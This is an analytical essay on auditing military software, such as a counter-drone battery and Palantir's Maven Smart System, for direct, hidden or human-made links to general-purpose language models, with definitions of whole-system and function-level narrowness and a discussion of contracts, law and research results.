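# Auditing military software architectures for links to general-purpose AI models

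## What the audit looks for, and who would want one

An auditor who examines a military system for links to general-purpose AI must determine whether a general-purpose model can shape what the system does, however its makers label the AI component inside it. A general-purpose model can do many unrelated tasks without anyone rebuilding it for each one. A narrow component is software that engineers built and tested for one bounded task, such as labelling vehicles in images. A supplier may call a whole system narrow because its visible AI part does one thing. The label may be accurate for that part, but a buyer can learn little from it about the whole system, since other software may pass the part's output to a general-purpose model or feed the model's answers back in.

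Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that defence contractors have built command software that automatically assigns tasks to drones and proposes kill chains (the steps from finding a target to striking it). The defence industry has also formed partnerships with leading AI companies, and Fujimoto and Benz think frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, will likely augment existing military tools. For the partnerships, they cite mostly the companies' own announcements, which are good evidence that the companies intend to connect their systems but don't reliably establish which systems have been connected.

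### The parts and the routes between them

A target classifier is a program that takes sensor data and gives each object a label from a fixed list. If a drone films a road, for example, the classifier might draw a box around a shape and mark it "tank". It can do nothing else. Nobody could ask it to translate a radio message, because it has no way to accept the request.

Battle-management software gathers positions, reports and the state of friendly units, and helps a headquarters decide which unit does what. A staff officer opens the map, sees the box that the classifier drew, and checks which artillery battery has the range and ammunition. Platforms such as the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses for intelligence and targeting, combine many such programs.

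Most of the general-purpose models at issue in military systems are large language models, which developers train on enormous quantities of text and which produce text in reply to text. An intelligence analyst might paste in forty overnight patrol reports and ask for a one-page summary. The same model could translate a radio message or write code without being altered.

The other three terms concern how programs exchange data. An application programming interface, or API, is a fixed format in which one program requests something from another and gets a reply. For example, mission-planning software sends a weather service a grid reference and a time, and receives a wind speed. A program can query a language model the same way, and this kind of link is a direct call. A plugin is an add-on that gives an existing program a new function without a rebuild. One plugin might let a unit's map application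 show where a hill will block the radio, and another might add a chat panel that uses a language model. A message bus is a shared channel on which programs post messages for other programs to read. When a radar posts an aircraft's track, the air-defence display and the airspace-control tool can both read it without contacting the radar.

A link is any route by which data passes between a component and a general-purpose model, and the auditor cares most about chains of links. Suppose the classifier posts the label "tank" to the bus. A language model that reads the bus writes a summary describing an armoured column on the move, the battle-management software moves the sighting up its list because of the summary, and the officer looks at it first. The classifier is unchanged, but the model's text has changed the order in which the officer considers possible targets. An influence path is a chain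 like this, along which a model's output can change a stated military function. How far the auditor follows a path depends on the system boundary, which determines what hardware, software and services count as part of the system.

Asking about influence paths also makes a supplier's assurance easier to check. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess using evidence and arguments. "No general-purpose model can alter the list of recommended targets" qualifies because a single influence path would refute it, whereas it is unclear what would refute "This is a narrow AI system". The paper also explains that the developer's own word is not enough, because outsiders are often badly placed to judge whether an organisation's conduct matches its stated principles. It proposes third-party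 auditing as an alternative to self-assessment.

### Who would need the answer

A procurement office needs the audit before signing, to know what it is buying and which companies the product will depend on. The 2026 order to remove Claude, Anthropic's language model, from US military systems gave American programme offices a concrete reason to care about those dependencies. The audit's findings may also become outdated after delivery. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* describes a proposed framework to speed the security authorisation and deployment of AI models on the Defense Department's enterprise platforms. The Senate committee's version, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*, directs the department to set up an ecosystem for agentic AI, meaning AI systems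 that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. An office that buys a classifier today should expect more AI models to be running alongside it in a few years.

Weapons testers have to know what they are testing. If an influence path runs through a language model, testing the classifier on ten thousand images leaves out part of what produces the recommendation. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate draft would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that covered systems work as anticipated in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. With so little money, testers would do well to find the links first and spend their trials on those.

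The nuclear provision in the same draft shows why a legislature might want an audit. It would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon. But Fujimoto and Benz describe a Pentagon strategy, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, that puts AI at the centre of how commanders interpret incoming information, and one of its five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and communications. The ban may not cover a model that summarises warning information for the person who decides. Legislators who worry about that summary would need someone to trace where it comes from. They may get help from OpenAI, which has its own interest as a supplier in this field. *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, which OpenAI published in August 2026, announced an initiative to give oversight bodies expertise and tools for following government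 use of AI.

An ally buying the system has worries that the seller may not share, such as whether the system sends the ally's data to a model on another country's servers, and whether a government or company abroad could switch part of it off. According to a University of Oxford expert comment (2026) on the Pentagon's dealings with Anthropic and OpenAI, neither company's agreement prohibits mass surveillance of foreign nationals, which has concerned US partners since Edward Snowden's disclosures about American intelligence gathering.

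A party to a future agreement on narrow military AI would have the hardest time getting an answer. Arms control has usually relied on physical measurement. Fujimoto and Benz recount that inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty measured neutrons to distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. Fujimoto and Benz find nothing comparable for AI, because methods for interpreting the inner workings of neural networks do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. An audit of connections requires less, since inspectors can discover that a configuration file links a model to targeting software without interpreting the model's internals. But they would still need access to a rival's classified networks, and the rival could change the file after they left.

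The last party is a model supplier whose contract bars some uses. It knows its own model well but may know very little about the software that uses the model's replies.

### OpenAI's limits as a test case

OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (8 July 2026) restates three contractual restrictions on its work with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The department may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons systems, or for high-stakes automated decisions. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presented the restrictions as current on 26 November.

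The principles OpenAI released with that post are less absolute than the list. They do not rule out targeting, but they call for heightened scrutiny of systems that automate substantial parts of the targeting process or perform critical targeting functions. Under the principles, reviewers should consider the system's role in targeting, how close it is to the use of force, and whether humans can effectively manage it. They do not require a human decision on every action, so long as people have made informed choices about the conditions of use, such as the type of target and the limits on time and area.

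Role and proximity are properties of the architecture. For example, a request for a language model to rank twelve sightings by urgency could come from an exercise planner, a relief convoy, or software that fills an artillery queue, and the wording might be the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, a reviewer has to know which program sent the request and what that program does with the reply.

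OpenAI's answer is to control where the model runs. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), first published in February, commits the company to a cloud-only deployment with its own safety filters, security-cleared staff involved, and no models on edge devices, meaning computers in the field such as one aboard a drone. The company says this lets it verify independently that the department respects the limits, and it argues that fully autonomous weapons would need edge deployment anyway. This is partly convincing, because whoever runs the service can inspect the traffic, and a filter may well catch a request that plainly asks for a strike decision. But the filter alone does not show how an innocuous-looking reply is used.

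Anthropic reportedly considered a similar compromise and turned it down. An unnamed source familiar with the negotiations said the company saw the divide between cloud and edge as "less a wall and more of a gradient", because drones can belong to networks that include cloud data centres. This account is second-hand, from the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, which was relaying a report in The Atlantic. The technical point does not depend on the source, because a drone with a working connection can act on an answer computed a thousand miles away.

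The contract's wording makes checking harder still. The passage OpenAI published bans the model from directing autonomous weapons by itself only where a law, rule or department policy requires human control, which is narrower than the headline restriction. A checker would therefore need to know both how the model connects to a weapon and which policy applies to that weapon. The contract's full text is also in dispute. Biddle (2026) obtained a version through a freedom-of-information lawsuit and reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that it asks for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected that language and that the document was a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours.

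### Whether any law requires narrowness

No treaty now requires military systems to be free of general-purpose models, and no US statute appears to either. Other countries may have internal procurement rules about this, but their defence ministries have little reason to publish them.

The closest international process concerns autonomous weapons. In November 2026, the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, gave government experts two years to develop an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the mandate leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that existing humanitarian law applies in the meantime, but its duties to distinguish civilians from combatants,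 avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions concern the attack, whatever software is used. A binding protocol on autonomy might not change this, because some autonomous weapons contain no AI, and a language model that briefs an officer who personally approves every strike does not make the weapon autonomous.

In the United States, a Defense Department directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons. The Senate draft would add supervision, means of intervention, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. By the Arms Control Association's account, these conditions concern control, testing and record-keeping, and none depends on whether the AI is narrow or general. The draft is still some way from becoming law. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, but the Senate had failed to open debate, according to MeriTalk's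 *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In mid-November, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still listed negotiating and passing a final bill as work Congress had left to do. For now, demand for such an audit has to come from contracts, test plans and policy.

### How it differs from a security audit

The audit for general-purpose models looks mostly for links that somebody built on purpose and with permission. A security audit checks whether an intruder can get in through weak passwords, out-of-date software, or traffic that an outsider can read or alter. A battle-management program might call a language model over an encrypted connection, inside a classified cloud, with every certificate in order. A security auditor could pass that link without comment, even though it might be the influence path that a weapons tester needs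 to know about. An old fire-control computer with a factory-set password and no link to an AI model would fail the security audit but pass the audit for general-purpose models.

A security assessment and an audit for AI links both start from network diagrams, software inventories and logs, so a team that has just finished one has done some of the work for the other. The risk is that an office treats a security authorisation as covering both. The Senate bill would standardise the Risk Management Framework, the US military's procedure for managing the security risks of its systems. But a more uniform security process will not reveal whether a language model helps to rank the target list unless someone adds that question to it.

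The auditor can deliver a finding about connections. It might state that, in the configuration installed on a given date, the target-recommendation function receives text from a language model through the message bus, or that the reviewers traced every interface inside the agreed boundary and found no such path. Other tests would measure the model's capability, so even a weak language model belongs in the finding if it has a route into the target list, while the strongest model does not if it runs on a laptop that exchanges no data with the system.

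## Why a narrow component does not make a narrow system

A counter-drone battery might have a camera that films the sky, a classifier that labels each moving object as a drone, an aircraft or a bird, and software that ranks the tracks in the order a gunner should deal with them. The supplier might sell the battery as narrow AI, arguing that the system is narrow because the classifier is its AI and does only one task.

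A tester can confirm that the classifier does one task, but this shows that the system is narrow only if the classifier is its only AI component. That may have been the case when the battery first shipped, with only ordinary code around the classifier. If an engineer later adds a language model that reads the tracks and writes an assessment of the likely attack for the ranking software to use, the battery is no longer a narrow system, even though the classifier's test results still hold.

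The supplier might strengthen the argument by checking every AI part and reporting that each one is narrow. That would settle whether the battery contains a general-purpose model, but not whether the system as a whole does narrow work. Suppose a headquarters connects a vehicle detector, a program that transcribes intercepted radio, a route calculator and a program that matches weapons to targets. None of them could do another's job, but together they carry out most of the steps from finding a vehicle to proposing a strike on it.

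The Maven Smart System was broadening before Claude became part of it. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, Katrina Manson, who has written a book about the programme, discussed how the team began with computer vision on drone footage. A colonel then pushed for something close to an "everything app", a digital map of the battlefield with AI built in, and the decision was controversial within the team.

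A system made only of narrow parts can be broad without being general, because it can do many jobs but only the ones its developers built into it. An auditor looking for general-purpose models would pass it, so a buyer who worries about how much of the targeting process the software automates has to ask about that separately.

### Two definitions of narrowness

A supplier who claims that a system is narrow could mean either of two things, and the buyer should make the supplier choose.

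A system has whole-system narrowness if no general-purpose model is inside the system boundary and none is reachable from it. "Reachable" covers traffic in either direction, so a system that takes in text written by such a model fails even if it cannot query the model. Without the reachability condition, a supplier could pass by drawing the boundary around only the classifier and leaving the language model on a separate server.

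A system has function-level narrowness for a stated function if no influence path leads from a general-purpose model to that function. The system may still contain such a model, even a powerful one. A supplier's claim of function-level narrowness is meaningless unless the supplier names the function.

The counter-drone battery can meet one definition of narrow without meeting the other. Suppose the army adds a language model that reads the fault log every night and writes a maintenance note for the workshop. The note goes to a printer, and the ranking software takes input only from the classifier, so the battery is narrow for the function "rank incoming tracks". The whole system is not narrow, because it has a general-purpose model inside the system boundary.

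Suppose, some months later, the workshop starts keeping a digital list of faulty cameras, which a script fills in from the maintenance notes. A programmer sensibly lets the ranking software read that list, so it gives less weight to tracks from a camera with a cracked lens. If the language model wrongly reports that camera four is faulty, the ranking software will move a real drone on camera four down the gunner's list. Nobody has changed the classifier or the language model, but the battery has lost its function-level narrowness. The architecture review's job is to trace such paths through a real system.

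### How the EU AI Act draws the line

The European Union's AI Act must also address when a model inside a system changes what the system is. Recital 97, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97*, says that the law should distinguish general-purpose models from AI systems. (Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the binding articles.) Article 3(63), quoted in JD Supra's *Zooming in on AI*, defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. *General-purpose AI models*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, contrasts such models with specialised ones trained for a single narrow task.

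*Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (gdpr.blog.hu, 2024) presents the Act's two descriptions of a general-purpose AI system. Article 3(66) defines it as a system that is "based on" a general-purpose model and has "the capability to serve a variety of purposes", whether people use it directly or build it into other systems. Under Recital 100, when a general-purpose model is integrated into a system or forms part of it, the system counts as general-purpose if, "due to this integration", it can serve a variety of purposes. The recital seems to reach further than the article, since a model can form part of a system without the system being based on it. But both require the system as a whole to be able to serve various purposes, so containing a general-purpose model is not enough to make a system general-purpose.

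The Act's test is more lenient than whole-system narrowness. The model that writes maintenance notes would probably not make the battery a general-purpose system under the Act, because it doesn't let anyone use the battery for anything new. The Act's wording also concerns the range of purposes a system can serve, not how much the model influences the system's output. A targeting tool that uses a language model only to rank targets might well fall outside the Act's category because it serves a single purpose, even though the model's output decides the ranking. A supplier who borrowed the European wording could call that tool narrow and badly mislead a weapons tester.

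Defence ministries do not have to apply these definitions to their weapons, because Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems marketed, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The definitions are still worth knowing because suppliers who also sell to civilian customers in Europe will already have used them to classify their products.

### Measuring a weak component with a strong partner

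A weak component in the field does not necessarily set a practical limit on the whole system, though a buyer might assume it does. Researchers have tested a similar idea by linking small language models to large ones.

*Minions* (Narayan, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of connecting a small model to GPT-4o, then a leading model, to answer questions about long financial reports, medical records and scientific papers. The small model ran on the user's device and had the whole document, while GPT-4o ran in the cloud and did not. In the simpler method, the models chatted freely until GPT-4o answered. In the other, GPT-4o wrote a short program that cut the document into pieces and paired each piece with a one-step instruction, such as finding the total revenue for 2015. The program ran on the device, where the small model answered each instruction or abstained. GPT-4o then received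 the useful answers and either replied to the user or wrote another round of instructions.

| Small model | Accuracy alone | Free chat with GPT-4o | GPT-4o splits the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | 14.0% | 23.6% ($0.028 a query) | 67.6% ($0.039) |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 21.3% | 51.8% ($0.010) | 66.2% ($0.052) |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 44.4% | 63.0% ($0.008) | 70.9% ($0.042) |

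GPT-4o scored 72.4% at $0.233 a query when it read the whole document itself. The larger Llama model with task-splitting came within two points of that score for less than a fifth of the price, though Narayan and colleagues counted the local computing as free.

Someone who tested the Qwen model alone would have found it nearly useless for this work and could not have predicted that the linked system would get two-thirds of the questions right. Knowing both models wouldn't have been enough either, because the same pair scored 23.6% or 67.6% depending on how the researchers joined them. The small models had trouble with multi-step instructions and long documents, and splitting the task avoided both problems.

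The experiment is an imperfect match for a military classifier because it used small models that are themselves general-purpose, so the link made them better at a task they could already attempt. A classifier that can only output "drone", "aircraft" or "bird" does not improve when it is linked to GPT-4o, but the whole system can answer more questions. For example, a language model that reads the labels can guess whether six drones belong to one attack.

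Later work also suggests that a system's strongest component does not set its limit, although GPT-4o alone still did best in the earlier work. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) let a small model call on larger ones and on tools such as web search. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions from many disciplines, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 4.7% with basic tools and 30.6% once it could also call larger models. After training for the role, a model of the same size reached 37.1%. GPT-5 with basic tools scored 35.1% and cost about three times as much per question, averaged over this test and another. Most of the researchers work at NVIDIA and were testing their own method, the lead over GPT-5 is small, and newer models have since overtaken these 2025 scores. But the jump from 4.7% to 30.6% is far too large for these caveats to explain.

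Extra links can also make a system perform worse. When Su and colleagues gave GPT-5 the larger collection of models to call, its score fell from 35.1% to 21.2% because it repeatedly delegated work to a smaller version of itself.

The model on a consumer device may produce very little of the system's output. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes models of 8 to 30 million parameters built for smartwatches and smart glasses. The model on the device writes the first four to eight words of a reply, and a cloud model takes over mid-sentence. An inspector who examined only the watch would find a tiny model that could not have written most of the reply.

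### Copied answers, generated code and summaries

The definitions are easy to apply when one program queries another, but some cases are less clear. In the most serious public example, no one has identified a connection between programs. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that an intelligence report circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

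The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* retells CNN's account in full. A Special Operations Command analyst gave a chatbot classified signals intelligence and open-source information, including details from a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a formal report, and sent it out. Aircraft were in the air and troops were preparing to board when officials rechecked the intelligence and called the operation off. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the report had the usual format, which may be why commanders treated it as routine.

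The account depends on four people whom CNN did not name, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that a former senior official told CNN the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones, so this uncertainty matters less for an audit.

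A chatbot's output nearly put armed troops on a Chinese ship. Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project pointed out in The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* that the analyst involved had used the chatbot rather than a specialised targeting tool. An auditor could therefore have examined every interface of every targeting program without finding a link to the model.

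An analyst who copies a model's answer into a report creates a link by hand. Auditors should include such links even though they don't appear on a network diagram, but should report them separately from software links. If every possible act of copying counted as a failure, no system with human users would pass. The auditor can state that no software carries a model's output to the target list, and then list the places where people type or upload text that could have come from a model. A headquarters can address those, for example by requiring analysts to mark which passages a model wrote and attach the original intelligence.

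Suppose engineers use a language model to write the battery's ranking software, then review the code, test it and install it. No model runs in the field. An auditor can reasonably pass the battery on both definitions, because the testers examined the same code that the gunner relies on, and no new answer from the model can alter it. A strict reader could still call this an influence path, since in one sense the model shapes every ranking the battery makes. The auditor should also record which code came from a model, because the buyer may want to review that code more closely.

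The verdict changes if the model writes code while the system is in use. GPT-4o did this in the Minions experiment, writing a new program for each round. *Should SLMs Be in the Driver's Seat?* (Radovič, Canini and Pejović, 2026) tested agents on everyday tasks in simulated apps. A cloud model wrote a program from the user's request, which then ran on the user's device, so the cloud model never read the emails or other data the program handled. The cloud model's part could continue after it delivered the program. If the program crashed, the device sent the error message back and the cloud model wrote another version, up to five times in all.

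A military system can have a link to a general-purpose model even if its data is private. The practical dividing line is the last acceptance test. If code written by the model can enter the target-ranking function after that test, and nobody has to repeat the test, an influence path exists. This includes cases where a model writes new detection rules and an automatic update installs them weekly.

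A general-purpose model that only summarises for a commander can still keep a targeting system from being narrow, depending on which function the supplier has named. The system is narrow if the function is "compute the ranked list of targets" and the summary appears on a screen beside the list, but not if the function is "choose which target to strike", because the commander reads the summary before choosing. The supplier has an obvious reason to prefer the first kind of function, so the buyer should describe the function by its effect in the world, such as which target a unit attacks and in what order. The draft US ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions leaves the same gap.

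*An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) gives some reason to take summaries seriously. It studies systems in which one model compresses a long input and another answers from the compressed text. Using a larger model to compress improved results more than using a larger model to answer. The answering model could not make up for what the compressing model had dropped. Unlike the answering model, a commander can ask to see the original reports, but one with three minutes to decide may read only the summary.

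### Objections to the criterion

An engineer might object that a tightly typed interface keeps the model's influence small, because the receiving program accepts only replies of a fixed kind, such as a number or one word from a list. A model that can return only "low", "medium", "high" or "unknown" can pass at most two bits of information per reply, and cannot send an instruction or a misleading paragraph.

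The amount of information a component returns is a poor guide to its consequences. One bit is enough to separate "hostile" from "not hostile". Radovič and colleagues gave programs written by cloud models a function that asked a small model on the device a single question and returned a typed value, often one choice from a fixed list. With the best of three cloud models, the function raised the share of tasks completed in the standard test set from 45.8% to 60.7%. On the tasks where the program included such a question, success rose from 13.8% to 48.3%. The gains were much smaller on a harder set of tasks, and the researchers think that longer instructions to the cloud model account for a little of the improvement. Even so, short and tightly limited answers often decided whether the whole task succeeded.

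The same researchers replayed identical questions to small models of different sizes. On constrained answers, a 2-billion-parameter model matched the 9-billion-parameter one in 91.6% of cases, while the larger model matched its own earlier answers in 97.0%. So a supplier could replace the model and change some of the answers without changing the interface or its documents.

A typed interface does make the system testable. If there are only four possible replies, a tester can feed each one to the ranking software and compare the results. If the ranking is the same every time, there is no influence path and the function is narrow. If the ranking changes, the tester at least knows the worst that a single wrong reply can do, which would be very hard to establish for free text.

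Another objection is that a language model may be only a convenient interface. An officer types "show me armoured vehicles north of the river since dawn", the model turns the sentence into a database query, and the database retrieves the matching records. On this view the model is just a better menu, and it seems fussy to say that including it stops the system from being narrow.

But a menu does the same thing every time, whereas the model has to interpret the sentence. If it reads "since dawn" as the last three hours when dawn was five hours ago, the officer sees a shorter list and has no reason to suspect anything is missing. ToolOrchestra shows how much this kind of choice can matter. With the same tools and models available, the score on Humanity's Last Exam ranged from 19.7% to 37.1% depending on which model decided what to call. Those models also reasoned about the answers, so a model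 that only writes queries would probably matter less.

The objection holds for some designs. If the screen shows the finished query in plain terms, the officer has to confirm it, and the full target list stays visible whatever anyone types, the model's output can do little to mislead the officer. An auditor could find that the function "produce the full target list" is narrow. The system as a whole would still contain a general-purpose model, and the supplier should say so.

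The last objection is that the criterion makes every connected system general. Most military software is connected to a network, and many of those networks now include language models. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform gives staff access to commercial models, and TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* cites the department's figure that more than 1.3 million personnel had used it within five months. If a network path to a language model is enough to fail a system, almost every system will fail, and the test will not help a procurement office.

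This objection has some merit, but a system can fail the test for whole-system narrowness without being general-purpose. Failing means only that the supplier cannot call the whole system narrow. The battery with its maintenance notes is neither narrow as a whole nor general in the European sense. Testing for narrowness at the function level also distinguishes between connected systems. Two batteries might share a network with the same language model, but if only one has ranking software that reads anything the model writes, only that one fails the function-level test. For most procurement offices, the function-level finding will be the useful one.

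The stricter definition is still useful when inspectors have little access or time. An inspector under a future treaty could show that a system lacked whole-system narrowness by finding just one general-purpose model inside the boundary. To confirm function-level narrowness, the inspector would have to follow every path from that model to the weapon, with the owner's engineers explaining which paths don't count.

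## Direct calls: APIs, plugins and coordinating software

A direct call from software to a model usually leaves more evidence than any other kind of link. Suppose the army gives the counter-drone battery a language model that judges whether several drones belong to one attack, and the ranking software uses that judgement. An auditor could find traces of the call at every step.

### The steps of a call and the evidence they leave

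The classifier has labelled six tracks as drones and output a short record for each, with a track number, label, confidence score, position and time. A language model takes in text, so a small program copies the records into a prompt template, a standing instruction with gaps for the data. The template might read: "Here are the current tracks. State whether they belong to one attack, and give a threat score from 1 to 10." Developers write templates in ordinary language and usually keep them in source code or a configuration file, so an auditor can search for them and understand them without much help. The template also shows what data goes to the model and what the developers want back.

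Palantir, which builds the Maven Smart System, describes the same step in the published manual for its commercial software. Palantir's *Blocks* describes a "Use LLM" (large language model) block, where a developer writes the prompt and picks the data to insert from a menu. The model has access only to what the developer provides, so the block records nearly everything that went in. The main exception is data that the model fetches through tools.

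Next, the battery's program sends the prompt to the model's address along with a credential, such as a secret key, which proves the program is allowed to use the model. The address will be in a configuration file and often in a firewall rule. The credential may be the better trace, because whoever runs the model will normally refuse requests without one. Their list of issued credentials is therefore a list of possible callers, though it will miss some programs if several share a key.

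The reply then goes through a parser, code that picks out the values the application needs. If the model replies "These tracks appear to be one attack; threat 8", the parser keeps the 8. An auditor can read the parser to learn which part of the reply the application uses and what happens when the parser can't read it. For example, if the parser turns an unreadable reply into a zero, a real attack will drop to the bottom of the gunner's list.

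Finally, the program writes the 8 into the threat-score field of all six tracks, and the ranking software sorts by that field. The program's account needs permission to write there, so the permission records show which fields a model's reply could reach. If the database keeps a history, that history also shows which account changed which value, and when.

Permissions can lead an auditor to overestimate or underestimate what a system can do. In Palantir's software, a function's edits to stored data take effect only when an "action", a predefined type of edit, runs the function. An auditor who found the editing step would also have to look for the action. Palantir warns that its row and column access controls limit what goes into a prompt but do not extend to the model's output. A model could summarise restricted reports and write the summary where people without access to those reports can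 read it. The company advises customers to add data markings that follow the information downstream.

An auditor should also check that the call actually happens. A developer may have abandoned the template after a trial, or nobody may ever have used the key. Run records help with this check. Palantir, for example, lets customers see how often a function built with its tools has succeeded or failed and how long each run took.

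### When the model calls the component

Calls can also go in the other direction, from the language model to other software. In tool use, developers give a language model a list of functions it may request, with a description of each. When the model's reply contains a request, the surrounding software runs the function and returns the result to the model. The battery's classifier could be one of those functions. If an officer types "what is over the north fence?", the model requests the classifier's output for camera four, receives the label "bird", and writes an answer.

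An auditor who searched the classifier's code for a link would find nothing, because the code contains no model address, key or prompt. The evidence is in the model's list of tools and in the classifier's log of incoming requests. If the classifier runs only when the model requests it, the model determines which images get classified, even if it cannot alter a label.

A plugin can create links in either direction. A chat panel that a unit adds to its map application may include its own prompts, model address and API key, while the map's original code stays as the testers approved it. An audit of the map application therefore has to list its installed plugins.

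According to Palantir's *Tools*, the builder of a chatbot on the company's platform can allow it to search stored objects, call functions, trigger operations in other Palantir applications and edit data. One setting determines whether an edit runs automatically or waits for the user's confirmation. By default, the chatbot uses the latest version of any function it calls, so someone could rewrite a function and change what the chatbot runs without editing the chatbot itself, unless the builder had fixed the version.

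In Palantir's function builder, the model can only request a tool, and the platform runs it with the permissions of the person who started the process. The same function could therefore do more when a targeting officer starts it than when a supply clerk does. An auditor has to know who uses the function to establish what it can change.

Developers once had to write a separate connector for each pairing of an AI application and a tool. Connecting ten applications to twenty tools could take two hundred connectors. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024, provides a common format, so the same job takes thirty pieces of software, one for each application and one for each tool. A program called a server publishes a list of tools, describing each one and the inputs it needs. The AI application fetches the list, gives it to the model, and passes the model's requests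 to the server.

The protocol helps an auditor because the server's list is in a standard, machine-readable form. But the list can change while the system runs, and an application may pick up a new tool without its own code changing. Palantir's *AIP features* also describes a version of the protocol that lets outside AI agents and coding programs query data and build applications on the company's platform. Those agents can run on models from outside the platform, so a list of the platform's own models could miss the ones they use. Since this is commercial documentation, Maven's classified version may well lack the connection.

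### How a coordinating layer hides the model

In many large systems, the application reaches models only through a coordinating layer, which decides which model or tool handles each request. The battery's ranking software might call an internal function named "assess attack" and get back a number. The model's name and the supplier's address would be stored only in the coordinating layer, so a reviewer who read only the ranking software could mistake the function for ordinary arithmetic.

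Palantir's coordinating layer is its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP). Palantir's *Foundry platform summary for LLMs* describes three connected products: Foundry, which manages data; AIP, which connects that data to language models; and Apollo, which delivers software updates. A model can be several steps away from the screen that an officer uses. *Model deprecation*, Palantir's guide to replacing models it is about to retire, explains that an application may call a model through a function or code further upstream. Whoever replaces the model may have to do it there, because the application has no model setting of its own.

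Administrators can also change which models are available without rewriting the applications. According to Palantir's *Enable AIP features*, each family of models is enabled, disabled or disallowed, and an administrator can enable a disabled family from a control panel after accepting its terms. Once an administrator has accepted a provider's terms, Palantir may enable further families from that provider, although the administrator can turn them off. Palantir's *Workflow Lineage* describes a tool that replaces the model in many functions at once. For commercial customers, Palantir's *Supported LLMs* lists models from xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google.

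Since a new model may answer the same prompt differently, Palantir strongly encourages customers to set up tests before choosing a replacement, but a weapons tester would want to make those tests compulsory. Palantir's *Model Catalog* says that every new model starts as "experimental", meaning it may be unstable or not fully supported. Administrators can block experimental models, and an auditor should check whether they have.

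A coordinating layer can make the audit easier if the auditor has access to it. Palantir's upgrade tool finds the functions and applications that depend on a model the company is about to retire. With a similar search for every model, an auditor could find these links from one place instead of reading each application's code.

An auditor cannot tell from the form of a reply what kind of model produced it. Palantir's *OpenAI's Decisions API is now supported in AIP through Direct OpenAI* (2026) announced in October that customers could use GPT-6 Luna, a general-purpose model, to evaluate text or images and return probabilities, scores or choices from a fixed list. An application could send it a photograph and receive "tank, 91%", as it would from a target classifier. The auditor would have to find out which model was behind the interface.

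### Inside the Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is probably the fullest public example of a coordinating layer between target detectors and a language model. The main account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It draws on public demonstrations, Katrina Manson's book and Palantir documents that the company has not published.

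Maven is the name of both a Pentagon programme and the software platform discussed here. The programme includes computer-vision models that find objects in drone and satellite footage. The platform takes in their detections and shows each one in a yellow box for an analyst to check. It also combines the detections with data from other sources. The version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024.

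An officer who selects a detection can see which aircraft or weapons are nearby. A recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks them, and the officer can compare the time to strike, distance and fuel required for each. The officer then orders the strike and watches the result through the same interface. None of these steps has to use a language model.

The language models come in through AIP. CSIS names three tools, and they create different kinds of links:

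- Maven Threads lets users work on documents they upload. The model's answer may go no further than the user's screen, but the user can copy it into a report.
- Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that have access to an organisation's information and tools. If they work like the commercial product, which Palantir now calls Chatbot Studio, some could edit data as well as answer questions.
- Maven Logic lets people build functions that use a language model, without writing code. A function like this could put a model's reply into a field that other software uses, even if nobody reads the reply first.

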